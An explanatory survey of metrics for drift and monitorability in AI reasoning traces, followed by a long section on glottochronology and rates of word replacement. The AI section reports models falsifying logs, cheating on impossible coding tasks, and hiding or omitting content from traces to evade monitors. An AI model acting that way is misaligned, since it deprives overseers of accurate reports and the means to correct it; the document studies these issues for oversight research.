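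μ_T(x) = 1/|S| × Σ_W [ 1/|P| × Σ_p f(x) ]

First-order transfer utility is the average of μ_T(x) over the grid X, which runs from 2% to 100% in steps of 2.

Suppose we use a coarser grid of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on the pens problem. A weak model that fails at the first two points and succeeds at the last two gives the trace a score of 0.5. But a trace that opens with "The answer is 31" would score 1, even though it explains nothing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a second-order score, which is high if the useful information is spread evenly through the trace:

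SOTU(T) = −Σ h(x) × ln h(x) / ln|X|

Here h(x) is the share of traces for which the weak model first succeeds at point x, and the score averages the result over the weak models. The score is 1 if first successes are split equally among the four points and 0 if they all come at the same point.

The study covered 12 open models and 7,033 questions from competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic tests, for a total of 84,396 traces. The main weak readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. For the transfer scores, the researchers kept only the 1,761 problems that all 12 large models had solved. This excludes the hardest questions, where legibility is most in doubt.

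Accuracy and first-order transfer utility had a rank correlation of −0.39, or −0.37 after controlling for length. A correlation of −1 would mean that the more accurate model always had the less useful traces. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the best-performing models rank lowest for transfer. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B, which ranked first for accuracy and 11th for transfer. But Kimi-K2 ranked third for accuracy and first for transfer, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth for accuracy and third for transfer. The overall ranks printed for the twelve models give a correlation of only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The narrow confidence interval around −0.39 presumably reflects the large number of traces.

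Length correlated more strongly with transfer, at +0.68, so long traces generally helped weak readers more. Adjusting for length or removing every fragment in which the answer had already appeared left the ranking of models fairly similar, so the score doesn't just measure length or leaked answers.

Roytburg and colleagues also tested whether transfer utility predicts how well weak monitors detect errors. They planted errors in traces and asked the monitors to judge which traces were wrong. In mathematics, transfer utility had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of Phi-3-Mini's flags that were justified, and 0.87 when the models had made the errors themselves. On the logic tests, higher transfer utility predicted fewer false alarms but not more caught errors. On the science questions, it predicted nothing once the researchers controlled for length, probably because the monitors didn't know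 enough science to check the facts.

Transfer utility is an imperfect measure of drift because it also falls when steps are missing. The trace "Three boxes. 31." would score badly despite its ordinary English. The study had no human readers, and nobody has shown how the score relates to them. Applying it to a series of checkpoints would require choosing the problems in advance, because otherwise each new checkpoint would change the list of problems that all of them had solved.

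### The share of words in the expected language

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) is one of the few public sources that measure drift over the course of training, whereas Jose and Roytburg and colleagues compared finished models. The researchers translated the GSM8K word problems into five languages and trained small models on them with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They then counted how many words in each trace were still in the language of the question. To do this, they removed formulas, split the remaining text into words and identified each word's language from its script, so Cyrillic letters counted as Ukrainian, Hangul as Korean and Latin letters as English.

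The most detailed published curve is for Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems. The Ukrainian share rises briefly, then falls sharply between about steps 100 and 250 as English replaces it. Accuracy rises sharply over the same steps. In the examples printed from this run, the model reasons in Ukrainian at step 100 and answers incorrectly, then reasons in English at step 200 and answers correctly.

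| Run | Point in training | Expected language | English | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Ukrainian | Start | 82.9% | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Llama, Ukrainian | End | 0.3% | 96.8% | 70.9% |
| Qwen, Korean | Start | 96.7% | 1.2% | 38.7% |
| Qwen, Korean | Step 1,000 | 94.3% | 3.1% | 42.3% |
| Qwen, Korean | Step 2,000 | 94.0% | 3.6% | 43.1% |
| Qwen, Korean, harder problems added | Step 2,000 | 14.5% | 80.1% | 47.5% |

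Two of the paper's tables imply different starting values for the Ukrainian run, 82.9% and 97.9%. The lower value is more likely to be right because it fits with an English share of 16%.

Simple extrapolation would have failed on both series. The first hundred steps in Ukrainian showed no sign of the collapse. In Korean, the share fell by only 0.3 points between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but a run with harder problems mixed in had lost almost all its Korean by step 2,000. Supervised fine-tuning on Korean solutions to the same harder mix left 96.8% of the words in Korean.

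The researchers' explanation is that the model occasionally produces English while sampling, English attempts succeed more often, and each success makes English more likely next time. Such a process looks sudden even if the odds of English grow by a constant factor. Suppose English starts at 1% and its odds against Ukrainian grow tenfold every 50 steps. Its share would be 9% at step 50, 50% at step 100 and 91% at step 150. A straight line through the first two points would give 17% at step 100.

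The argument in RL's Razor is weakest when the starting model has few good solutions to keep, as in this run. The model couldn't reliably solve the problems in Ukrainian, so the advantage of English compounded with every update.

The next table gives the share of words in the expected language at the end of training, for all fifteen combinations of language and small model.

| Language | OLMo2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-1.5B |
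|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.3% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
| Japanese | 2.3% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Korean | 14.3% | 82.4% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 1.4% | 84.1% | 8.3% |
| Ukrainian | 0.3% | 0.3% | 99.3% |

No measured value falls between 15% and 82%, so a forecaster would do better to give the probability of a jump across that gap than a narrow range around a central estimate.

Small changes to the training setup can determine whether a model keeps reasoning in the target language. Lowering the sampling temperature in the Ukrainian run from 1.0 to 0.8 raised the final share of Ukrainian from 0.3% to 81.2% and reduced accuracy from 70.9% to 65.6%. Rewarding the model directly for using Ukrainian kept the share above 80% but lowered accuracy to about 62%. The researchers see a general trade-off between accuracy and staying in the language, but it isn't universal. Llama gained 16.3 points on the Thai problems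 while still writing mostly in Thai, nearly as much as it gained by switching away from Ukrainian.

These curves are useful evidence of how fast wording can change, but a switch to English hardly makes a trace less legible to an English-speaking monitor. The count also can't detect drift within a language, so a trace consisting of "disclaim disclaim illusions" would score as 100% English.

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much traces mix languages. They used a program to identify the language of each line, then calculated the entropy of the languages' shares. A set of traces that is half English, 30% Chinese and 20% French has an entropy of 1.03 nats, and a set in a single language has zero. In logic puzzles with English prompts, mixing was almost absent, with entropy of 0.02 or less for R1 and the three R1-trained models they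 compared with their base models. Mixing was more common with prompts in most other languages and increased with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, average entropy across languages rose from 0.11 on elementary mathematics to 0.39 on college mathematics.

Entropy would be a poor choice for tracking a training run, because it is zero when a model has switched languages completely as well as when it hasn't switched at all. In the Ukrainian run, the entropy of the word shares falls from 0.44 to 0.02 nats, which would look like an improvement in consistency.

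### Surprise under a frozen model

One measure that works within English is the surprise of each token, −ln q, where q is the probability a language model assigns to the token in context. If that model's weights stay fixed, a rise in average surprise between training checkpoints must come from changes in the traces.

If the frozen model assigns a probability of 0.2 to "make" in the sentence "Three boxes of 12 make 36" and 0.5 to each of the other five words, the average surprise is 0.85 nats per word. Replacing "make" with "glimmer", to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million, raises the average to 2.88.

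Unfortunately, the frozen model also adjusts its predictions to the text it has already read. It gives "the librarian" a low probability the first time a trace uses the term for its grader, but a high one by the tenth. A private term that the trace uses consistently therefore adds little to the average surprise. Similarly, after ten repeats of "disclaim", the model gives an eleventh a high probability, so a long run of repeats can score as more predictable than ordinary prose. A forecaster could reduce both problems by counting the tokens whose surprise exceeds a high threshold and by scoring short passages separately.

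Average surprise also depends on how varied the model's wording is. For a model π and a frozen reader q,

average surprise = entropy of π + D(π‖q)

If a model starts using "Let me check" every time, the entropy falls and the average can fall too, even while other parts of the vocabulary drift.

The calculation can also run the other way, with each checkpoint scoring a fixed set of traces and answers written by people. This comes close to Sullivan and Koller's LD, because the unknown human probabilities that make LD impossible to compute cancel out when we compare two checkpoints:

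LD(πₙ₊₁) − LD(πₙ) = E_H [ ln πₙ − ln πₙ₊₁ ]

An estimate needs only a sample of human traces with their answers, but even that is hard to collect because people seldom write down everything they think while solving a problem. The estimate would also, like LD, count uniform wording as drift.

### Word frequencies and the vocabulary of o3

A cheaper approach is to count words at two checkpoints and measure the distance between the distributions. KL divergence is awkward here because it becomes infinite if a word appears at one checkpoint and never at the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two:

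JS(A, B) = ½ D(A‖M) + ½ D(B‖M), where M = ½ (A + B)

Suppose that when a model's reasoning trace introduces a check, the word used at the earlier checkpoint is "check" 90% of the time and "verify" 10%. At the later checkpoint, it is "check" 60% of the time, "verify" 10% and "marinade" 30%. The average distribution is 75%, 10% and 15%, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.12 nats. The maximum is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which occurs when the two checkpoints have no words in common.

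Distances are much smaller when measured over a whole vocabulary. A new word that makes up one in every thousand words adds only about 0.0003 nats. Chance alone would produce a distance of roughly 0.01 nats between two samples of 100,000 words from the same checkpoint, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The distance between checkpoints therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance between two halves of one checkpoint's traces.

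Counting particular words avoids some of this noise. Words that o3 uses unusually often, such as "illusions", "vantage", "disclaim" and "watchers", are obvious candidates. Most of the public evidence about them consists of examples. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes earlier work on such oddities as only qualitative, and a commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* accepts that the weirdness is real but calls the examples cherry-picked.

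Even a simple count of rare words needs a lot of text. If a word appears 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, as "wait" did in early OLMo-3, a sample of 100,000 tokens will contain about four. If the rate stayed the same, about one such sample in twenty would still contain eight or more by chance, so a single count of eight is weak evidence that the word has become twice as common.

Legibility also depends on position within the trace. According to nostalgebraist, a typical o3 trace on a hard science question starts in strange but legible shorthand and soon turns into strings like "vantage parted illusions". If later checkpoints write longer traces, a larger share of each trace will fall in that late stage, and the average frequency of "illusions" will rise even if its frequency at any given position hasn't changed. Counting the word at fixed distances from the start would separate the effect of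 longer traces from a change in how the model writes.

It is uncertain whether OpenAI's later models have become easier to read. Some readers find GPT-5.1's traces more human than o3's. But Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in OpenAI's later Codex 5.3 were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% in GPT-5. That is about a 34-fold increase, but the figures come from separate models with different training, so they don't measure a rate of drift. The foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had degraded into repetitive loops.

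### A monitor's success rate

The most direct test of whether traces are useful for oversight is to give them to a monitor and see how often it is right. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers published at the end of 2025, scores the monitor as

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Xiong and colleagues used this kind of product, which multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), the share of harmless cases that it clears. Flagging cases by coin flip scores 0.25, and flagging everything scores 0.

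The researchers rejected F1, a more common score, because it depends on how often the model misbehaves. In the log-falsification test for o3, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% at a late training checkpoint to 0.7% in the deployed model. A monitor that correctly classified 99% of bad cases and 99% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.99 at the checkpoint and 0.58 on the deployed model, but its g-mean² would be 0.98 for both. That makes g-mean² the better choice for comparing checkpoints, although at a misbehaviour rate of 0.7%, a thousand attempts contain only about seven bad cases from which to estimate the TPR.

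The researchers built three kinds of test to check the monitor's verdicts. Outcome-property tests use tasks where the result reveals the behaviour. If a model's code passes the tests for an impossible programming task, the model must have cheated. Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer, so that a monitor can look for one of them in the trace. For example, a model that correctly works out the speed of a short-lived particle must have used one of a few results from relativity. A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used no valid route, so the researchers set the TNR to 1 for these tests.

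Intervention tests work like the planted hints in Xiong and colleagues' experiment. Suppose a model follows a planted hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses at random among four options. It will choose the hinted option in 25% of attempts without the hint and 85% with it. The researchers can attribute only the 60-point difference to the hint with certainty, so they require the monitor to flag only 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the answers that match the hint. The hint actually caused 94% of them, so a monitor can miss a quarter of the real cases and still get the maximum score for sensitivity. The problem shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer without the hint.

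Longer traces were generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even at the largest scale then in use. When the researchers deliberately trained models to hide things in their traces, the tests detected the concealment.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's other finding, that o3's vocabulary shifted. The monitor was GPT-5 Thinking, which is also from OpenAI and has similar verbal habits to o3, so it may well understand wording that a person couldn't. A term like "watchers" can also make monitoring easier once the monitor knows what it refers to. And since longer traces are easier to monitor, growth in length during training could hide some of the harm that odd wording does to monitoring. The paper argues that the score would drop if odd language concealed anything relevant. That is reasonable for this monitor, but it doesn't show that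 a human could read the same traces.

The comparison between models shows even more clearly that legibility and monitorability are different. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes readable English, but it had the lowest monitorability score of any model on the tests that didn't involve tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2, a small DeepSeek model and o3 all had a similar trade-off between trace length and monitorability.

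*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) released most of the test sets and the code for g-mean², along with a filter that makes the intervention scores less sensitive to questions where the measured effect is mostly noise. Outside researchers can now run many of the same tests on any open series of checkpoints.

### Less written reasoning and more control over it

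By late 2026 the outlook for monitoring reasoning traces had become less encouraging, mostly for reasons unrelated to wording. In March, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". In November the company published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which concludes that traces will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable. The study tracks two measures that the researchers call imperfect proxies for monitorability: how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Better base models and some architecture changes increase the first. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase the second.

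The study measures the quality of base models by perplexity, the exponential of a model's average surprise when it predicts ordinary text. A lower figure means a better base model, but it does not measure whether the model's later traces are readable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning. This weakens Korbak and colleagues' case for reading traces, because as models improve, fewer tasks are hard enough to require written reasoning.

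The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported similar trends in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers monitors that read a model's actions as well as its reasoning, so some of the decline may not involve the reasoning trace.

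According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved much harder mathematics problems without written working than any model the institute had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to, but they struggled to keep doing so in very long traces. The institute gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use without being told to.

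In its standard monitorability tests, OpenAI found that Astra is less monitorable than earlier models, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

None of this is language drift, so counts of odd words and average surprise might not change, and a readability grade could improve. Transfer utility would probably fall if models omitted steps that a weaker model needed, and g-mean² would fall if they omitted the thoughts that revealed their misbehaviour. A forecaster who used g-mean² alone would therefore record a decline for Astra and could easily mistake it for language drift.

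## Dating languages by a constant rate of word replacement

Glottochronology uses the share of basic vocabulary that two related languages still have in common to estimate when they separated. The American linguist Morris Swadesh developed it around 1950 and modelled it on carbon-14 dating. A carbon-14 atom has the same chance of decaying every year, so the fraction that survives in a piece of wood gives the wood's age. Swadesh assumed that speakers also replace basic words at a steady rate. Most historical linguists have since rejected the idea of a universal rate, but newer dating methods still start from a similar model in which words drop out over time.

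### The word list and the cognates

In *Lexico-statistic dating of prehistoric ethnic contacts* (1952), Swadesh listed 200 meanings that people everywhere need to express, such as "water", "dog", "two", "to die" and "I". He started with 215 and dropped those that caused trouble in many languages, such as "brother", "six" and "to cook". For each meaning, the linguist writes down one ordinary word, preferring a single word to a phrase, and leaves a gap if the language has no simple equivalent. In 1955 Swadesh published a shorter list of 100 meanings, which left out those whose words changed most easily.

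Basic words last longer than the rest of the vocabulary. Lees (1953), in *The Basis of Glottochronology*, found that modern English had kept 76.6% of the Old English words on the basic list, but only 56.8% of about a thousand words from a dictionary that also covered religion, government and military life.

To compare two lists, linguists decide for each meaning whether the two words are cognates, meaning that they descend from the same earlier word. Resemblance alone isn't enough, so they look for regular correspondences between sounds, such as the English "t" that matches a German "z" in "two" and "zwei", "tongue" and "Zunge", and "tooth" and "Zahn". *Evolution of the lexicon* (Serva, 2025) gives the example of Portuguese "leite" and Greek "gála", which both mean milk. They are cognates, but only a reconstruction of the sound changes reveals it.

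The words must also have kept the same meaning. English "hound" is a cognate of German "Hund", but the ordinary English word for the animal is now "dog", so the two languages count as a mismatch for that meaning. Borrowed words count as mismatches too, if the linguist recognises them as borrowed.

### From a decay rate to a date

Suppose every word on the list has the same small chance λ of dropping out in any year. This is the replacement rate. If N words are left, the list loses λN of them a year on average:

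dN/dt = −λN

The yearly loss shrinks as the list of survivors shrinks, so the share of the original words left after t years is

N(t) / N(0) = exp(−λt)

Linguists usually quote the retention rate r, the share of the word list left after a thousand years. After t thousand years, the surviving share is r^t. At r = 0.86, a language keeps 86% of the list after one thousand years and 86% of 86%, or 74%, after two thousand.

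For two languages with a common ancestor, a word still matches only if both have kept it. Each keeps it with probability r^t, so if the losses are independent, the share c that they still have in common is

c = r^t × r^t = r^(2t)

Taking logarithms gives the dating formula:

t = ln c / (2 ln r)

For two languages that share 74% of the list, with r = 0.86,

t = ln 0.74 / (2 × ln 0.86) = −0.301 / −0.302 ≈ 1.0

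so they split about a thousand years ago. The formula assumes that both languages replace words at the same rate, and that losing a word in one doesn't make its loss in the other more likely.

The result depends heavily on r. Lees estimated it at 0.8048 ± 0.0176 for the original 215 meanings, and Swadesh at 0.86 for the 100-meaning list. Serva uses a replacement rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year, a value credited to Swadesh.

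| | Meanings on the list | Retained per thousand years | Replacement rate per year | Age of the split if c = 74% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lees | 215 | 80.5% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 690 years |
| Swadesh | 100 | 86% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,000 years |
| Serva | 207 | 87% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,080 years |

Swadesh removed unstable meanings from the 100-word list, so it should have a higher retention rate. But Serva's list is nearly as long as Lees's, and its replacement rate is about a third lower.

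Serva checked that rate on 60 varieties of Malagasy, the language of Madagascar. The calculation used only pairs of varieties whose last common ancestor was the ancestor of the whole group, which Serva dates to 1,350 years ago. It gave most weight to pairs spoken far apart, because neighbours borrow words from each other. The result agreed with 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. But the 1,350-year date comes from an earlier study of Malagasy dialects that Serva co-wrote, so the check may not be fully independent.

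### Tests on languages with written histories

To measure r directly, linguists need a language with dated texts from two periods. Lees collected 13 such comparisons, including Old English with modern English, Middle Egyptian with Coptic, and classical with modern Chinese. Retention ranged from 76.0% per thousand years for Egyptian to 85.4% for German and Swedish. Swadesh had similar figures and thought they agreed too closely to be a coincidence.

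Lees found that if every language had the same underlying rate, the probability of that much variation arising by chance was below 1%, so the rates probably differed. He suggested that errors in dating the old texts might account for some of the variation, and argued that the average rate was still good enough for practical use.

The 13 comparisons are a narrow sample. Six start from Latin and two from ancient Greek, and all but the Egyptian and Chinese cases are Indo-European. All of the languages also had a long written tradition, which may slow change, so the rate may not apply to unwritten languages.

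Lees also used the formula to date some splits with known histories. German and English share 58.5% of the list, which puts their separation at 716 AD, with a 90% range from 470 to 962. The Germanic invasions of Britain began in about 449, just outside that range. The formula dated the split between Turkish and Azerbaijani to 1424, although Turks had been in Anatolia since about 1000. It dated the split between Turkish and Uzbek to about 1000, which fits the history well. Lees attributed the late dates to continued contact, since people who trade and travel keep sharing new words after their dialects begin to separate.

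### Icelandic, Norwegian and Greenlandic

Knut Bergsland and Hans Vogt published the most damaging test of the constant rate in *On the Validity of Glottochronology* (1962). They chose languages whose histories they could check against other evidence. Icelandic had replaced only about 4% of its basic words per thousand years and Riksmål, the literary form of Norwegian, about 20%, whereas Swadesh's rate predicts 14% for both.

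The contrast was even greater between two closely related dialects in Greenland. Guy's *Bases for New Methods in Glottochronology* cites retention rates of 53.7% per thousand years for East Greenlandic and 97.2% for West Greenlandic.

The next table shows the date the formula gives, assuming the standard 86% retention rate, for two languages that split exactly a thousand years ago and changed at these rates.

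| Rates of the two languages | Share still in common | Estimated age of the split |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the standard rate | 74% | 1,000 years |
| Both like Icelandic | 92% | 270 years |
| Icelandic and Riksmål | 77% | 880 years |
| Both like Riksmål | 64% | 1,480 years |
| East and West Greenlandic | 52% | 2,160 years |

The estimate for Icelandic and Riksmål is nearly right because one language replaced its words slowly and the other quickly. A linguist who tested the formula only on that pair might conclude that it worked. Two slow languages would seem to have separated much more recently than they did, and the Greenlandic pair would seem more than twice as old as it was. Guy calculates that the gap between 74% and 52% is far too large to be due to chance, even with a list of only 100 words.

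*Which languages have changed the most drastically in the last 1000 years?* (2017) attributes the rapid change in Inuit to a taboo on the names of the dead. When someone died whose name was an ordinary word, or sounded like one, people stopped using that word. It might return a couple of generations later if anyone remembered it. A linguist who knows only the modern languages cannot allow for the effect of such a custom.

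The Russian linguist Sergei Starostin defended a modified form of the method. He found that the Riksmål list contained 15 or 16 words borrowed from other Germanic languages, mostly Danish. Without them, Riksmål had replaced only 5 or 6 words in a hundred per thousand years, close to the Icelandic figure. This answers the Norwegian case well, but it doesn't obviously help with East Greenlandic, where taboo could have removed native words without any borrowing. The modified method also works only where linguists know a language's history well enough to identify its loans.

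### Loans, synonyms and disputed cognates

Undetected borrowing can make a split look older, when words from a third language replace inherited ones, or more recent, when the two languages borrow from each other. Suppose two languages share 60 inherited words out of 100, and one has borrowed ten more from the other. If linguists don't detect the borrowing, the count rises to 70, and at r = 0.86 the estimated age falls from about 1,690 years to 1,180.

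Languages often have more than one word for a meaning, so the linguist has to choose which one to compare. Serva mentions that Italian has two words for cheese. "Formaggio" matches French "fromage", while "cacio" matches Spanish "queso", so the choice makes Italian appear closer to one language or the other.

Experts also disagree about cognates. Petroni and Serva (2009) warn in *Lexical evolution rates by automated stability measure* that the counts can vary from study to study, and the method's founding data show such variation. Swadesh found that modern English had kept 85% of its Old English list, while Lees and a colleague, apparently using the same list, found 76.6%. At Lees's average rate, a thousand-year-old Old English text would appear to be 750 years old by Swadesh's count and 1,230 by Lees's. Their papers also report different retention rates for German, 78% and 85%, although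 both credit the work to Lees and G. J. Metcalf.

### Why old dates are less certain

Serva shows that chance would limit the accuracy of the dates even if all of Swadesh's assumptions were correct. A piece of wood contains so many carbon-14 atoms that their average behaviour is almost perfectly predictable, but a word list has only 100 or 200 words. For a list of M words, the standard deviation of the shared fraction is

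√( c(1 − c) / M )

Two languages that separated a thousand years ago are expected to share 74% of a 100-word list, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. About 95% of such pairs would share between 65% and 83% of the list, which the formula would convert into ages from 630 to 1,420 years. A list of 207 words narrows the range to 740–1,280 years.

The margin of error, in years, grows with the age of the split between two languages. Lees calculated that with a list of 215 words, the 90% margin is 215 years either side for a split 1,000 years ago, about 1,300 for one 7,000 years ago and nearly 2,800 for one 10,700 years ago. As a percentage of the age, the margin is largest for very recent splits, because so few words have changed. It is about half the estimate for a split 119 years ago.

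For the oldest splits between languages, a few doubtful words can noticeably change the estimated date. After ten thousand years at the standard rate, two languages would share only about 5 words in 100. If a linguist mistook two chance resemblances for cognates and counted 7, the estimated age would fall by about 1,100 years. Old cognates are also the hardest to recognise, which is why Serva puts the method's limit at around six thousand years. Guy adds that some words last longer than others, which makes old splits look too recent.

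### Family trees with variable rates

According to *Quantitative methods for Phylogenetic Inference in Historical Linguistics* (2014), historical linguists disapprove of glottochronology partly because rates of word replacement vary. Evolutionary biologists had a similar problem with species whose DNA changed at different speeds, and linguists adopted some of the biologists' methods.

Even without a known rate, comparing two languages with their other relatives can show which of the two has changed more. If X has kept three times as many of the original words as Y since they separated, X will on average share three times as many cognates with any more distant relative as Y does. Guy applied this idea to Akei and Sakao, two languages of Santo, an island in Vanuatu. They shared 33.5% of the list, but Akei shared about 1.4 times as many words with languages outside the island as Sakao did. Guy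 inferred that Akei had kept about 69% of their original common vocabulary and Sakao about 48%.

This gives the relative speed of change but not the date. If Akei kept words at the standard rate for the longer list, 81% per thousand years, the languages separated about 1,750 years ago. If Sakao did, they separated about 3,440 years ago. The usual formula, which assumes both changed at the same rate, gives roughly 2,600 years. Word lists measure the amount of change, which is the rate multiplied by the time, so fast change over a short period looks the same as slow change over a long one.

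When linguists know how long ago two languages split, they can use the number of changed words to calculate an average replacement rate for that part of the language family. Pasquini and Serva (2018), in *Stability of meanings versus rate of replacement of words*, give the example of Iceland, which was settled from Norway in about 900 AD.

Bayesian methods combine many such clues. The linguist makes a table with a row for each language and a column for each set of cognates. For the meaning "dog", German and Swedish both get a 1 in the column containing "Hund" and "hund", while English gets a 0 there and a 1 in the column containing "dog". A statistical model gives the probability of the table for any proposed family tree, assuming that words appear and disappear at certain rates along its branches. A program combines this probability with prior assumptions about trees, dates and rates, then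 samples thousands of trees, picking more probable ones more often. The spread of dates in the sample shows how uncertain the estimated date is.

*Language-tree divergence times support the Anatolian theory of Indo-European origin* (2003), by Russell Gray and Quentin Atkinson, is the best-known early example of dating languages without assuming a constant rate of word replacement. They used known historical events to date some of the splits between languages, then let the rate vary between branches while smoothing out abrupt changes. They estimated that the Indo-European family first split about 8,700 years ago. Later programs estimate the tree, the rates and the dates together, and usually let each branch have its own rate within a range that the data help to determine.

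### The dispute over Indo-European

The date is evidence for where the family began. In one theory, early farmers spread the languages from Anatolia, in modern Turkey, more than 8,000 years ago. In another, herders spread them from the steppe north of the Black Sea about 5,500 to 6,500 years ago. Gray and Atkinson's result supports the Anatolian theory.

Chang, Cathcart and colleagues (2015), in *Ancestry-constrained phylogenetic analysis supports the Indo-European steppe hypothesis*, objected that the programs used in such studies could place Latin on a side branch, next to the ancestor of French and Spanish. Some of the change between Latin and its descendants is then left off the branches leading to the modern languages, which makes the estimated rate of change too slow and the root of the tree too old. When Chang and colleagues forced ancient languages such as Latin to be direct ancestors,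 the dates fell within the range of the steppe theory.

Heggarty, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Language trees with sampled ancestors support a hybrid model for the origin of Indo-European languages*, used new word lists and a model that inferred whether each ancient language was a direct ancestor of modern ones. They dated the origin of the family to about 8,100 years ago. They argued that surviving written languages often differ from the everyday speech that modern languages come from.

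Pasquini and Serva's work on the Romance family gives some independent support for this in the case of Latin. They compared 55 modern Romance varieties with two word lists, one for literary Latin of about 150 AD and one for Vulgar Latin, the everyday speech of the late Roman Empire. If a form of Latin is the ancestor, the meanings whose words have stayed closest to it should also have the most similar words across the modern languages. This correlation was much stronger for Vulgar Latin. They conclude that literary Latin was probably a side branch, so a tree that forces it to be the ancestor is wrong, at least in detail. But the two forms had been diverging for only a few centuries, so a tree that put literary Latin on a long separate branch would also be wrong.

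A fairly small error in the estimated rate can change which theory the date supports. If the true age is 6,500 years and the estimated rate is 20% too low, the calculation gives about 8,100 years. Bayesian methods are better than Swadesh's formula because they allow for differences in rate and show the resulting uncertainty, but they still need reliable dates and sensible assumptions about how much rates vary.

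### Measuring words by their letters

Other researchers use the Levenshtein distance instead of judging which words are cognates. This distance is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or substitute to turn one word into another. In *Automated Words Stability and Languages Phylogeny* (2009), Petroni and Serva divide it by the length of the longer word, so that one changed letter counts for more in a two-letter word (1/2) than in an eight-letter word (1/8). They average the result over the whole list and convert the average into a date with a logarithmic formula like Swadesh's.

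A program can compare the word lists in moments, while a linguist judging every pair of words by hand for the 60 Malagasy varieties would have to make 366,390 decisions. The method also gives everyone the same answer from the same lists. But it can make severe mistakes on individual words. Italian "cacio" and Spanish "queso" are cognates but have a distance of 0.8, while English "much" and Spanish "mucho" are unrelated but have a distance of 0.2.

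The distances can still be informative when averaged over a list, because they also reflect gradual changes in words that both languages have kept. These changes happen more often than outright replacements, so they provide more evidence about elapsed time. In Serva's model, using them roughly halves the random error in dating splits up to three thousand years old. But the model assumes that letters change at a constant rate, and the same kind of assumption failed for whole words.

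Critics objected that Petroni and Serva's Indo-European tree split Armenian off early instead of grouping it with Greek. Petroni and Serva replied that linguists still disagree about the oldest branches. A broader test used the Automated Similarity Judgment Program, a database of short word lists from nearly all the world's known language families. For 52 language groups dated from history, inscriptions or archaeology, the estimates were off by an average of 29% of the estimated age, or about 1,450 years for a split estimated at 5,000 years ago.

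## Why some words and some periods change faster than others

Words on the same list change at very different speeds, which is one reason the constant replacement rate failed. Indo-European languages all use a form of the same ancient word for "two", but they have dozens of unrelated words for "tail", including German "Schwanz" and French "queue". Much of the difference correlates with how often people use a word. The pace also varies between periods, possibly because languages change faster when they split.

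### Common words last longer

Pagel, Atkinson and Meade (2007), in *Frequency of word-use predicts rates of lexical evolution throughout Indo-European history*, estimated a separate replacement rate for each of 200 basic meanings, using word lists from 87 Indo-European languages. Such rates are easier to grasp as half-lives. The half-life is the time after which a word has an even chance of having lost its place to another. For a replacement rate of λ per year,

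half-life = ln 2 / λ

Swadesh's retention rate of 86% per thousand years corresponds to a half-life of about 4,600 years. Pagel and colleagues estimated half-lives ranging from about 750 years for the fastest-changing meanings, such as "dirty", to more than 10,000 years for the slowest, such as "two".

They then looked up how often people use the words for each meaning in modern English, Spanish, Russian and Greek. In all four languages, the words for common meanings had been replaced more slowly. Frequency accounted for about half of the variation in rates, which is a lot for a single cause in linguistics, but there are many exceptions. Some appear in Petroni and Serva's stability scores, which measure how similar the words for a meaning are across 50 Indo-European languages. Common words such as "you" (0.45) and "three" (0.44) have the highest scores, but "feather" (0.231) scores higher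 than "hand" (0.223) and much higher than "water" (0.184), even though people surely talk about water more than feathers.

Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond Indo-European. In a 2018 follow-up, Pagel and Meade found that the words for one to five also change exceptionally slowly in the Bantu and Austronesian families. In *The shape and tempo of language evolution*, Greenhill, Atkinson and colleagues (2010) found that rates of change in Austronesian correlate with those in Indo-European for vocabulary, but not for features of grammar.

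Pasquini and Serva's results were less encouraging. Because Latin is on record, they could directly calculate how fast the word for each meaning was replaced in the Romance languages. The rates varied widely, and the order of the meanings from stable to unstable differed noticeably even between two branches of Romance. It bore no resemblance to the order in Malagasy, an Austronesian language. The Malagasy dialects have been separating for only about 1,350 years, so only a few words have changed and chance has a large effect on the ranking. Still, using one family's ranking to predict change in another would lead to many mistakes.

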